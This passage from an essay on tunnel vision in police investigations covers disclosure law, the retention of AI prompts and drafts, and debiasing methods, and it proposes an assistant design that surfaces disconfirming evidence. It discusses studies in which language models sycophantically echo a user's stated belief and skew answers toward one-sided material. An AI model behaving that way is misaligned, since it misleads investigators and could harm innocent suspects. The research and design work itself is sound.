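The police are still expanding their use of AI in other ways. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence* lists trials of software that summarises case files. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced a Copilot Centre of Excellence for the autumn, to help forces share prompts and lessons. It came out in the same week as Police Professional's article on the pause. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, expect the national programme to speed up adoption. Their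 list of possible uses includes generating witness statements and summarising information to support charging decisions. In both cases, a model's choice of words or evidence could affect whether a suspect faces trial.

### England's duty to investigate in both directions

In a criminal investigation in England and Wales, the law requires more balance than West Midlands Police showed. The two-way duty that applied in the Liam Allan case comes from the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996. Under the code, investigators must also record and keep information that may be relevant. Prosecutors must then disclose material that could reasonably undermine their case or assist the defence.

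In Hale's case, the duty applies before anyone finds the toll record. The detective should look for where his car was when the fire started, an obvious question, even if she is sure of his guilt. Asking an assistant only for "Evidence that Hale set the fire" may be a sensible first step, but it doesn't fulfil her duty because she has pursued the inquiry in only one direction.

The code also notes that negative information is often relevant, and gives the example of people who were at a place at a particular time and saw nothing unusual. A laboratory report showing no petrol on Hale's clothes is the same kind of information, so the police would have to keep it even if a summary left it out.

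These rules did not apply to the Maccabi decision, because the force was advising on a licence for a public event, not investigating a crime. No defendant had a right to see the unused material, and no defence lawyer reviewed it. The Sunday Times, the inspectorate and MPs did much of the checking after the advisory group had decided. In a criminal case, the defence has a formal chance to find mistakes like these, but only if the police keep the material and pass it on.

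### The American duty to disclose

American constitutional law focuses on what the prosecution discloses. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, withholding material evidence that favours the defendant violates due process, even if the prosecutor acts in good faith. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. That probability need not exceed 50%, but it must be high enough to undermine confidence in the verdict.

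The Court applied the rule to a series of police omissions in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995). A Louisiana jury had convicted Curtis Kyles of murdering a woman in a supermarket car park and sentenced him to death. The defence had not received several eyewitness statements, some of which fitted Kyles poorly. It also had not received inconsistent statements by an informant whom it accused of the murder, or a police list of the cars in the car park that night. The prosecution argued that the killer had left his own car there and driven off in the victim's, but Kyles's car was not on the list.

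The Court overturned the conviction by a vote of five to four. Three more trials ended without a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1998.

The list of cars shows how hard this sort of evidence can be to retrieve. It helped Kyles because his car was not on it, so a search for his name or number plate would not have found the list. Someone had to ask which cars were there and notice that his was missing. The list was weak evidence by itself, since he could have collected the car before the police wrote down the numbers.

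*Kyles* also requires courts to consider all the withheld evidence together. Suppose the rest of the evidence gives odds of 19 to 1 that Hale set the fire, a probability of 95%, and each of the four notes in his favour independently halves those odds. One note would leave the probability at about 90%, and a prosecutor might think that change too small to matter. All four would reduce the odds to 19 to 16, or about 54%. An assistant that assessed one document at a time could therefore find none of the four important enough to disclose, although together they make it only slightly more likely than not that Hale set the fire. The arithmetic shows why the Court refused to judge the items separately, though the legal test isn't a calculation of this kind.

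The Court also held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of favourable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. A prosecutor can't satisfy this duty by relying on a detective's one-sided summary. In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the Court said that a prosecutor whose file contains evidence highly probative of innocence should be presumed to recognise its significance, even if he has overlooked it. After *Agurs*, it would be difficult to argue that an assistant's failure to return the toll record excuses the failure to disclose it.

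But *Brady* does not impose England's general duty to look for evidence that helps the suspect. If the toll company has the record and the police never ask for it, the prosecutor usually has nothing to disclose. If an assistant makes a detective too sure of Hale's guilt too early, the record might never enter the file, and the American rule would then offer Hale little protection.

Some states require more disclosure than the Supreme Court does. Texas passed the Michael Morton Act in 2013, two years after Morton's release. It requires prosecutors to keep a record of what they hand over and to disclose evidence that tends to negate guilt, whether or not they think it would have changed the result. This removes a judgement that tunnel vision could distort, although someone must still recognise that a document helps the defence.

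### Do police have to keep prompts and drafts?

Whether anyone can investigate an assistant's influence depends on which records survive. In the Maccabi case, the missing notes of the Dutch meeting made it harder to tell what the police had misheard from what they had exaggerated. A missing prompt creates the same problem, because readers can't tell from an AI answer alone what the user suggested to the model.

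England's existing rules seem to cover many prompts in criminal cases. As the Liam Allan case illustrated, officers who search a large download with keywords should record the words they use. A question typed into a retrieval assistant serves the same purpose as a list of keywords, so there is the same reason to record it. The 1996 Act's code also requires police to keep draft witness statements that differ in content from the final version. If a model drafts the neighbour's statement and she corrects "it was his car" to "I think it was his car", the police should keep both versions. These are inferences from general rules, which courts may interpret differently.

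American constitutional law offers less protection here. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that when police fail to preserve evidence that might have helped the defendant, they violate due process only if they acted in bad faith. A defendant who has never seen a deleted prompt will struggle to prove that it would have helped him, or that the police deleted it for that reason.

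The argument over drafts has centred on Draft One, which the American company Axon sells to police. It drafts an officer's report from body camera audio, and the officer must check and approve the result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to avoid creating disclosure problems for the company's customers.

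Without the software's draft, a defence lawyer can't tell which words in the final report the officer wrote and which the officer left in place. Suppose the report says that Hale "became aggressive". If the officer added this, it is the officer's own description, which a lawyer can test in court. If the software wrote it after misreading a raised voice, the officer may have accepted it without much thought and may later remember the encounter that way. The recording helps to establish what Hale said, but it doesn't show whether the officer or the software chose the word "aggressive".

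California's SB 524 addresses this directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. When police use AI to write all or part of an official report, the law requires:

- a statement on the report that AI helped to write it, and the name of the program;
- the officer's signature, confirming that the officer has reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
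- the first AI draft, which the agency must keep for as long as it keeps the report;
- an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio from which it worked.

California law requires an agency that uses Draft One to keep the first draft, regardless of how the software handles drafts in other states. Utah's narrower 2025 law requires a disclaimer and the author's confirmation that the report is accurate.

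A rule like SB 524 would have made the West Ham error easier to trace if it had applied in Birmingham and staff had obeyed it. They might not have, because the use of Copilot there was unauthorised, and a detective who hides her use of a chatbot is unlikely to label the report or save the draft.

The California law also covers AI used to write reports better than AI used to investigate. It requires the agency to keep the first draft but doesn't expressly require it to keep the prompts. Suppose the detective spends a morning asking an assistant about Hale, becomes convinced of his guilt, and then writes her report without help. She could argue that AI wrote no part of the report, so there is no AI draft to keep. Yet her exchange with the assistant may have influenced the case far more than using AI to edit her report would have.

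Police and prosecutors have some good reasons to resist keeping everything. Prompts may name informants or reveal a prosecutor's legal strategy. The federal rules of criminal procedure already shield many internal documents that government lawyers and agents write while working on a case, although those rules don't displace *Brady*. Officers who expect a defence lawyer to read their questions may also avoid speculative ones, such as "Could someone else have done it?", even though these are often the ones that uncover evidence against a theory.

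Storage is a weaker objection to keeping these records. A year of a detective's prompts and answers might take up less space than a few minutes of body-camera video. Disclosure is a separate decision, which can be made later only if the record still exists. Sensitive prompts can stay secret unless a judge decides the defence should see them, as already happens with other confidential material.

To investigate a suspected case of sycophancy, a reviewer would need the full conversation, any stored profile and standing instructions, the passages that the search returned, and the version of the model. The last question and answer wouldn't be enough, because the detective may have revealed her theory ten messages earlier, or the assistant may have stored it from a previous chat. With these records, the reviewer could remove the detective's opinion, ask the same question again and see whether the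 answer changed. She would need to repeat this several times, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts.

*Kyles* suggests that the defence could use such a record even if every answer was accurate. The Court noted that the undisclosed statements would have let Kyles's lawyers attack the reliability of the investigation, including the police's failure to consider the informant as a suspect. A log with forty questions about Hale and none about the owner's insurance would support a similar attack. A log could also help the prosecution if it showed that the detective had asked where Hale's car was, searched for other suspects and still found good reason to charge Hale.

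## Procedures that make investigators weigh the opposite case

Someone who reads a log of one-sided questions months later may find that the detective never tested her theory. Psychologists, intelligence agencies and police forces have looked for ways to make investigators test their theories while the result can still change the case. Their methods are older than AI assistants, but many software designs are based on them.

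### Warnings and training

The easiest method is to tell investigators about tunnel vision. In *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt*, Maegherman (2023) reviews the remedies that researchers have proposed for legal decisions and concludes that none is yet reliable. Training against bias usually has a limited effect that fades. One reason may be that people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In a survey of forensic examiners, most agreed that bias was a problem in forensic science, fewer thought it was a problem in their own field, and only a small minority thought it might affect them.

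People can also accept the advice but apply it to only one side. Dutch judges told Maegherman that they knew they should consider alternative scenarios, but their answers suggested that they mostly tried to verify the main scenario or disprove the alternative. In the warehouse case, that would mean looking for proof that Hale set the fire and for proof that the owner didn't. Both searches favour Hale's guilt, although the second feels open-minded.

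Practice with feedback may work better than a lecture. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, cite an experiment in which one session of a video game reduced players' biases for at least two months. The game measured how players gathered and interpreted evidence, then showed them their mistakes. They also cite a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made people less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked. The detective in Hale's case could use the same technique by asking, "Would I have wondered who was driving if the toll record had put Hale's car outside the warehouse?"

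### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), and American and British government handbooks for analysts include it. Its main steps are:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, and then the evidence.
2. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence.
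3. Work along each row, marking whether the evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent evidence in each column, ignoring the consistent evidence. The hypothesis with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and write down what future evidence would change it.

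Here is a small matrix for the warehouse fire. It includes one new piece of invented evidence, Hale's fingerprints on an office door inside the building.

| Evidence | Hale set the fire | The owner had it set | The fuse box failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale's fingerprints on an office door | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Hale's car at the gate that evening | Consistent | Neutral | Neutral |
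| Toll record puts his car sixty miles away when the fire started | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Locksmith says the intruder had a key | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Owner doubled the insurance | Neutral | Consistent | Neutral |
| Inconsistent items | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A detective who considers only the first column will count the fingerprints against Hale. But Hale used to run the warehouse, so his prints would be on that door no matter who or what started the fire. If the chance of finding them is 95% whether or not he is guilty, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the detective's odds of his guilt don't change. The matrix makes it easy to see that evidence which fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help her choose between them.

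The final count is harder to defend. It puts the owner first, but perhaps only because nobody has looked for evidence against him. The count also gives no weight to Hale's car at the gate, and it would give none to his can of petrol or his remark that the place deserved to burn. Dhami and colleagues make a similar objection, and add that ACH ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that scientists should try to disprove their theories. A single black swan disproves the theory that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen. The toll record is less conclusive, because Hale could have lent someone his car. Most evidence in a criminal file only makes a theory more or less likely, so investigators should count evidence for it as well as evidence against it.

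### Tests of ACH

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, first had a half-day of training in the method. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group.

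The training did change how analysts worked. Twenty trained analysts considered how well the evidence distinguished between tribes, compared with eight untrained analysts, and 15 checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with one. However, only three used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 untrained analysts. Most trained analysts also broke the central rule, which was to count only the inconsistent evidence. Five followed it, while 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

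The untrained analysts showed little of the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Sixteen of them drew a matrix without being asked, and few relied only on supporting evidence. But nobody had given them a favourite tribe or a reason to defend one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ACH doesn't make a neutral analyst more accurate, but weaker evidence about whether it would help a detective who already wants to arrest Hale.

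*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a companion paper about the same experiment, found that statistically combining analysts' estimates reduced error by 61%. Combining estimates works best when people make different mistakes, and five detectives who all heard at the same briefing that Hale did it may well make the same mistake.

In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used a task closer to police work. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, statements from two informants, and official ratings of the informants' reliability. Participants first gave the probability they attached to terms such as "likely" and to each reliability rating, so the researchers could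 calculate what each person ought to conclude.

Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects the two informants to be right 55% and 95% of the time. The background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, the weaker informant agrees, and the stronger one says he is a gang member. The odds that he is a street artist are then:

75/25 × 55/45 × 5/95 ≈ 0.19, or a probability of about 16%

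Real participants were far more cautious. Their own ratings implied answers that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, but the answers they gave, once adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away. ACH didn't help with this, nor did it stop people from giving the two possibilities a combined probability above 100%. It may even have made them less consistent. When two cases were mirror images of each other, the ACH group's answers differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the other group, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

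The most damaging result shows that people can fill in an ACH matrix without properly considering how reliable the evidence is. When participants had rated a source as no better than a coin toss, its claims should have had no effect on the matrix, but the researchers estimated that they had about 32% of the effect of a perfectly reliable claim. If such an informant said that the suspect was a gang member, participants tended to mark the statement as consistent with his being one.

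Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's answers were consistent, not whether they were true, since the cases had no right answer. But other tests are hardly more favourable:

- Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 people evidence in stages, so that they could form a theory before evidence against it arrived. ACH reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis. It didn't help the experienced ones, who were less biased to begin with.
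- Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to British intelligence analysts. According to Karvetski and Mandel, it prevented neither confirmation bias nor the effects of the order in which people read the evidence.
- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case and taught them either ACH or some general facts about bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and both became less sure of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix.

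The last of these is the closest to a criminal investigation, but every group in it received instruction, so the students might have been just as open-minded without any.

These tests give a police force little reason to adopt all of ACH. It still seems worth keeping the habit of asking whether a piece of evidence would exist even if the hypothesis were false, which investigators can do without a matrix.

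### Scoring two stories on paper

In *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool*, the Dutch psychologist Eric Rassin (2018) tested a simpler procedure. He had people read a case and judge the suspect's guilt. Some also read an alternative scenario in which the suspect was innocent. Others read the alternative and then scored how well each piece of evidence fitted each scenario. Scoring the evidence helped to reduce tunnel vision, while only reading the alternative was less effective. O'Brien similarly found that arguing against one's own suspect reduced bias but naming extra suspects did not.

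For Hale, the form would have two columns, one for "Hale did it" and one for "somebody or something else did". The fingerprints would fit both columns equally well. His threat would fit the first column better, and the toll record would fit the second. Unlike ACH, the form lets evidence count in either direction, and a detective could fill it in quickly.

However, *The effect of confession evidence on conviction* (Niccolson and Rassin, 2024) found that considering an alternative culprit did not make police officers less ready to convict. Niccolson and Rassin gave 230 Dutch officers a case with strong evidence against the main suspect. He also confessed in two of the three versions, and in one of those two, the officers had to consider how well each piece of evidence fitted him and an alternative culprit.

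The null result has at least two explanations. Officers may complete the exercise without changing their minds, as the research on experienced investigators would suggest. Or perhaps the evidence fit the main suspect better, so an honest comparison should still have pointed to him. The confession made no difference either, so the officers may have made up their minds before they reached it. Because a form that made officers doubt every suspect equally would be no improvement, a fairer test would use one case with a guilty suspect and one with an innocent suspect, and check whether the form lowered confidence only in the second.

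### The Schiedam Park murder

In June 2000, a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. He killed a ten-year-old girl, and her friend, an eleven-year-old boy, survived by pretending to be dead. Police suspected Cees B., a passer-by who had called for help. He confessed under questioning and soon took it back. The boy's description of the attacker didn't fit him, and DNA from the crime pointed to somebody else, but the courts convicted him. In 2004 another man confessed, and his DNA matched.

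The official review of the case led to changes in how the Dutch police investigate serious crimes. In 2006 they introduced "critical review", in which people from outside an investigation challenge the team's reasoning. Renze Salet and Jan Terpstra of Radboud University studied 26 of these reviews and interviewed police representatives. They report in *Tegenspraak bij de politie* (2013) that the reviews had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. They still recommend keeping critical review, despite its demands on scarce police staff.

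Salet and Terpstra found that reviewers face a dilemma between distance and involvement. A reviewer who keeps her distance may not know the case well enough to find its weak points, and detectives can dismiss her as someone who doesn't understand it. If she works closely with the team, she may come to share their view of the case, as the crime analysts did in Kerstholt and Eikelboom's experiment. Giving the reviewer the file before anyone tells her whom the team suspects might partly solve this problem.

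This study has the advantage of covering real investigations, but it can't show how those 26 cases would have turned out without a review. "Concrete effects" also need not mean that a team dropped an innocent suspect, since a review has an effect even if it only leads detectives to collect one more statement that strengthens their case.

A critic may need to argue for another suspect as well as point out weaknesses in the case. Maegherman describes an experiment by Tenney and colleagues in which people returned fewer guilty verdicts when the defence argued that someone else had committed the crime than when it only attacked the evidence. This suggests that the reviewer in Hale's case should argue as strongly as she can that the owner did it, rather than just list the problems with the case against Hale.

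Timing probably also matters. According to research that Maegherman cites, people who know in advance that they will have to explain a decision tend to explore the evidence more widely, while those who find out afterwards tend to justify what they have already decided. In another experiment she describes, prosecutors leaned towards confirming a suspect's guilt after deciding to charge him, but not before. The Birmingham advisory group asked for its "slightly more clear rationale" after the police had made their recommendation about the away fans, when a request for reasons is most likely to produce excuses. A critic should therefore review the case before the arrest if possible, and certainly before the charge.

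Investigators' answers may also depend on what the critic asks for. Maegherman and colleagues told people to explain their verdicts under either Dutch rules or the more demanding German ones, which require judges to address evidence for a version of events they reject. Those following the German rules wrote more about the exonerating evidence, but they convicted just as often. Investigators could likewise learn to fill in an "evidence against" box without letting that evidence influence their conclusions.

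### Controlling the order of information

Linear sequential unmasking is meant to delay the forming of a theory, whereas critics and forms are meant to make an investigator question a theory she already holds. The original version applies to forensic comparisons. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. She can revise her notes later, within limits, but the first version stays on record.

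In 2021 the psychologists Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version of the procedure for other kinds of decisions. A crime scene investigator, for example, would look at the scene and write down a first impression before hearing that detectives suspect suicide. Where possible, examiners also rank the information they need by how relevant it is to the decision, how objective it is, and how strongly it could bias them, and they start with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing.

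The method could prevent what happened in the Mayfield case, where Terry Green changed most of his original markings after he saw Mayfield's print. A rule that limited such changes, or made him justify each one, would have given the second examiner an obvious reason to worry, though the two men's prints would still have been unusually similar.

The order of information can also influence judges. Maegherman describes a German experiment in which trial judges, unaware they were taking part in an experiment, read identical proceedings after seeing different information about the case. 82% of those who had first seen mostly incriminating information would have convicted, compared with 53% of those who had first seen less incriminating information. Along with the studies of fingerprint experts and crime scene investigators, this is strong evidence that early information can bias experienced professionals,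 but it doesn't show that sequential unmasking, as a complete procedure, leads to more correct decisions.

The method also suits fingerprint examiners better than detectives. An examiner doesn't need to know that Hale lost his job, but the detective does, because it's part of the case. She can still control some of the order in which she sees the evidence. Before searching his phone records, she could write down what she expects to find if he set the fire and what she expects if he didn't. If he did it, his phone should probably have been near the warehouse when the fire started, unless he left it at home. If the records show it was sixty miles away, her note will make that harder to dismiss. A colleague who doesn't know that Hale is the suspect could also check the toll records for every car seen near the warehouse that week.

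### Evidence from people who do the job

Many studies of these methods use students, volunteers or intelligence analysts. The evidence from working professionals is thinner, and much of it doesn't test whether the method improves decisions:

| Method | Professionals studied | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Forensic examiners, in a survey | Few think that bias affects them |
| ACH | 50 British intelligence analysts | No clear gain in accuracy |
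| Scoring two scenarios | 230 Dutch police officers | No effect on readiness to convict |
| Outside critics | Dutch police, in 26 real reviews | Concrete but limited effects, with no comparison group |
| Control over order | Judges and forensic examiners | Early information can bias them, but the full procedure remains largely untested |

The use of outside critics is best supported by evidence from real investigations, while controlling the order in which people see information has the best explanation of why it should work. The two would work well together, since a critic who reads the file before hearing the team's theory is more likely to reach her own view. Scoring both scenarios is easy enough to be worth trying, but the study of Dutch officers is a reason not to rely on it.

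All of these methods depend on the evidence in front of the investigator. Judges told Maegherman in interviews that the documents prepared for them may include a witness who identified the suspect and leave out another who didn't recognise him. Careful scoring would not reveal the second witness. Similarly, if the detective builds her matrix from an assistant's answer to "Evidence that Hale set the fire", it will have no row for the toll record.

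## Building and testing assistants that bring out disconfirming evidence

An assistant could run the searches that a detective who is sure of her suspect wouldn't think of, including the one that finds the toll record. Nobody appears to have tested such an assistant as a whole on criminal files, but researchers have tested several of its parts separately, usually on other tasks.

### A design in seven steps

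1. Summarise the file before the user names a theory.
2. Reword the user's question so that it no longer assumes the answer.
3. List rival explanations, including "something else".
4. Search for evidence for and against each explanation.
5. Select passages for relevance and for coverage of every explanation.
6. Show the evidence in a table, without picking a winner.
7. State what the software did not search.

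In outline, the program is short:

```
summary = summarise(file)              # before the user types anything
query   = reword_neutrally(user_question)
rivals  = list_explanations(file, query) + ["something else"]

pool = search(file, user_question) + search(file, query)
for r in rivals:
    pool += search(file, expected_if_true(r))
    pool += search(file, expected_if_false(r))

chosen = select(pool, relevance, coverage)
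show(summary, table(chosen, rivals), counts(pool), not_searched(file))
```

### Keeping the theory out of the question

If the software writes its summary as soon as the detective uploads the file, her opinion of Hale can't affect it. She can also compare later answers with that summary. No one seems to have tested this step directly. The reasoning behind it comes from sequential unmasking and O'Brien's experiments.

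Rewording the question has better support. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters and turned each into ten statements of the same claim, some plain and others beginning with words like "I believe" or "I am convinced". They put all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 score the answers for sycophancy. Answers to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher than answers to the questions, which showed almost no sycophancy.

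The team then compared ways of reducing the effect. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, the results for statements were:

| What the model received | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The statement, with no remedy | 1.13 |
| The statement, and an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| An instruction to turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
| Only a question, which another model had written from the statement | −0.55 |

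The best method hid the user's claim from the model that answered. A police assistant could do this easily, since one model can reword the detective's message as a question and pass only that question to a second model. But the prompts in the experiment were about hobbies, relationships and health and had no clear right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that rewording makes answers more accurate.

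An assistant also has to reword a search more than a chat message. Changing "Hale set the fire" to "Did Hale set the fire?" removes the claim but keeps the name, so the assistant also needs a version without the name, such as "What caused the fire?" Leung's co-author Oleg Urminsky says in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that the effect of the original wording disappeared on the topics where Bing made one-sided searches more balanced.

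The assistant should show the detective the new wording, because Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could subtly change what a user meant. It should also run her original question, because she may need every record of Hale buying petrol to apply for a warrant, and an answer about fuse boxes would not include those records.

### Choosing passages for every explanation

Since adding "for" or "against" to a search does little, the assistant should work out what the file would contain if an explanation were true or false. If Hale drove to the warehouse, his car should have been near it when the fire started. The assistant can then search for his number plate, which could match the toll record.

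The searches will usually return more passages than the model can use, so the software has to choose. One simple rule picks passages one at a time, always taking the passage d with the highest score:

score(d) = λ × rel(d) + (1 − λ) × new(d)

Here rel(d) is the passage's highest similarity score across the searches, from 0 to 1. For each explanation, the table has one cell for evidence in favour and one for evidence against, and new(d) is 1 if the passage would fill an empty cell and 0 otherwise. At λ = 1 the rule uses only relevance, and lower values give more weight to coverage.

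This differs from a common method called maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which also picks passages one at a time but subtracts points for similarity to those already chosen:

MMR score(d) = λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

MMR avoids repetition, but varied passages can all support the same conclusion. The passages about Hale's petrol, his dismissal and his remark that the place deserved to burn share little wording, so MMR might select all three.

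Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested how true but one-sided documents affect a model's answers to 210 controversial questions. They added such documents to a collection until these made up an average of 19% of the debate documents on each topic, then scored the answers from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). As a remedy, they gave the model two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, and told it that its material might be unbalanced.

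| Method | Documents added in favour | Documents added against |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Warning only | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Balanced documents and warning | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Changing the documents helped much more than the warning did. MMR scored +0.20 in the first case and −0.15 in the second. It was clearly worse than balancing in only the second case, even though it gave the model slightly fewer of the added documents.

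The software must classify each passage as supporting or opposing a theory, and this would be harder with police evidence. Yang and colleagues trained a small model that labelled about 90% of the added documents correctly, and most of its mistakes confused support with opposition. But those documents contained explicit arguments for one side. To label a toll record, which contains no argument, a model would have to estimate whether the record is more likely to exist if Hale set the fire or if he didn't. The detective should be able to see and correct the label.

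### The arson file again

Suppose the assistant lists four specific explanations for the warehouse fire: Hale set it, the owner had it set, the fuse box failed, or the teenagers' rubbish fire spread. With λ = 0.5 and invented relevance scores, the rule would choose notes in this order:

| Order | Note | Relevance | Empty cell it fills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbour saw Hale's car at the gate | 0.90 | For Hale | 0.95 |
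| 2 | Toll record | 0.86 | Against Hale | 0.93 |
| 3 | Electrician's warning about the fuse box | 0.80 | For the fuse box | 0.90 |
| 4 | Guard saw teenagers burning rubbish | 0.76 | For the teenagers | 0.88 |
| 5 | Owner doubled the insurance | 0.70 | For the owner | 0.85 |
| 6 | Locksmith says the intruder had a key | 0.50 | Against the fuse box and the teenagers | 0.75 |
| 7 | Hale's remark that the place deserved to burn | 0.84 | None | 0.42 |
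| 8 | Hale bought petrol | 0.80 | None | 0.40 |
| 9 | Letter dismissing Hale | 0.74 | None | 0.37 |

The original leading query returned none of the four notes in Hale's favour. With the same limit of five results, this method returns all four, raising recall of disconfirming evidence from 0% to 100%.

But it now shows only one of the five notes against him, along with four in his favor. If the detective starts with odds of 1 to 4 and uses the same likelihood ratios, the notes she sees give 1/4 × 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/32, or a 3% probability that Hale is guilty. The whole file supports 33%, so the balanced selection would make her far too ready to clear Hale, after the leading query had made her far too suspicious of him.

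Showing nine notes would solve the problem here, but not in a file with hundreds of passages about Hale. The table should therefore also give the number of passages found for each cell:

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Hale set the fire | Car at the gate, and 4 more | Toll record |
| The owner had it set | Doubled insurance, and 1 more | None found |
| The fuse box failed | Electrician's warning | Intruder had a key |
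| The teenagers' fire spread | Guard's sighting | Intruder had a key |
| Something else | None found | None found |

The empty cell beside the owner doesn't make him a stronger suspect. Perhaps nobody has asked where he was that night.

The assistant could still miss the toll record. The record ranks second only because the assistant had Hale's number plate and searched for it. If no document in the file connects the plate with Hale, the record won't appear, and the locksmith's statement will take fifth place. Recall then falls to three out of four, and the missing record is probably the most important of the four. The cell for evidence against Hale would read "None found", which the detective could mistake for proof that no such evidence exists.

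The seventh step is meant to prevent that mistake. Below the table, the assistant would list the searches it ran, any recordings or handwritten pages it couldn't read, and obvious records missing from the file. She could work out what to do next from an entry such as "No search for Hale's number plate, because the file doesn't give one."

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

The table draws on *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* by the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023). Most decision-support systems recommend an answer and then explain why it is right. Miller argues that people often don't engage with these explanations. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the options and leaves the judgement to the user. In his example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who selects one of the three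 sees which features of the lesion support it and which count against it.

The user can begin with a theory. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. A detective who suspects Hale on the first day could work the same way as the most successful trainees.

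Miller wants users to control which options they explore. That may suit a doctor with no favourite diagnosis, but a detective could choose to explore only Hale. The seven-step design therefore searches every explanation automatically.

Tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses had low, medium or high prices, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI recommended a price, people gave the same answer as the AI in 74% of the cases where it was wrong. When they saw only evidence for and against each price range, this fell to 53%. But they also disagreed with the AI more often when it was right, in 24% of cases instead of 18%. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and participants followed it.

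In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could click to see evidence for and against this did no better than those without any AI, and took about ten seconds longer per estimate. Only 63% of them opened both sides every time. Detectives might be more diligent, but it is safer to show both sides without requiring a click.

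Accuracy may not be the only thing to measure. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles as a stand-in for forensic analysis. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether some of them shared a particular theme, which resembles deciding whether scattered evidence forms a pattern. Overall accuracy was similar with and without AI, but people who received the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes. The researchers measured this threshold, c, as:

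c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people say yes when the theme is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when it is absent. Z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A plain recommendation lowered c by 0.19. For an analyst with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a drop of about that size would raise them to roughly 77% and 14% if her ability stayed the same. She would miss fewer guilty suspects and accuse about four more of every hundred innocent ones.

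People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI. But a version that offered both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives lowered the threshold by 0.21. If this carries over to police work, putting "Most likely: Hale" above the table could undo some of the table's benefit.

### Opposing agents and devil's advocates

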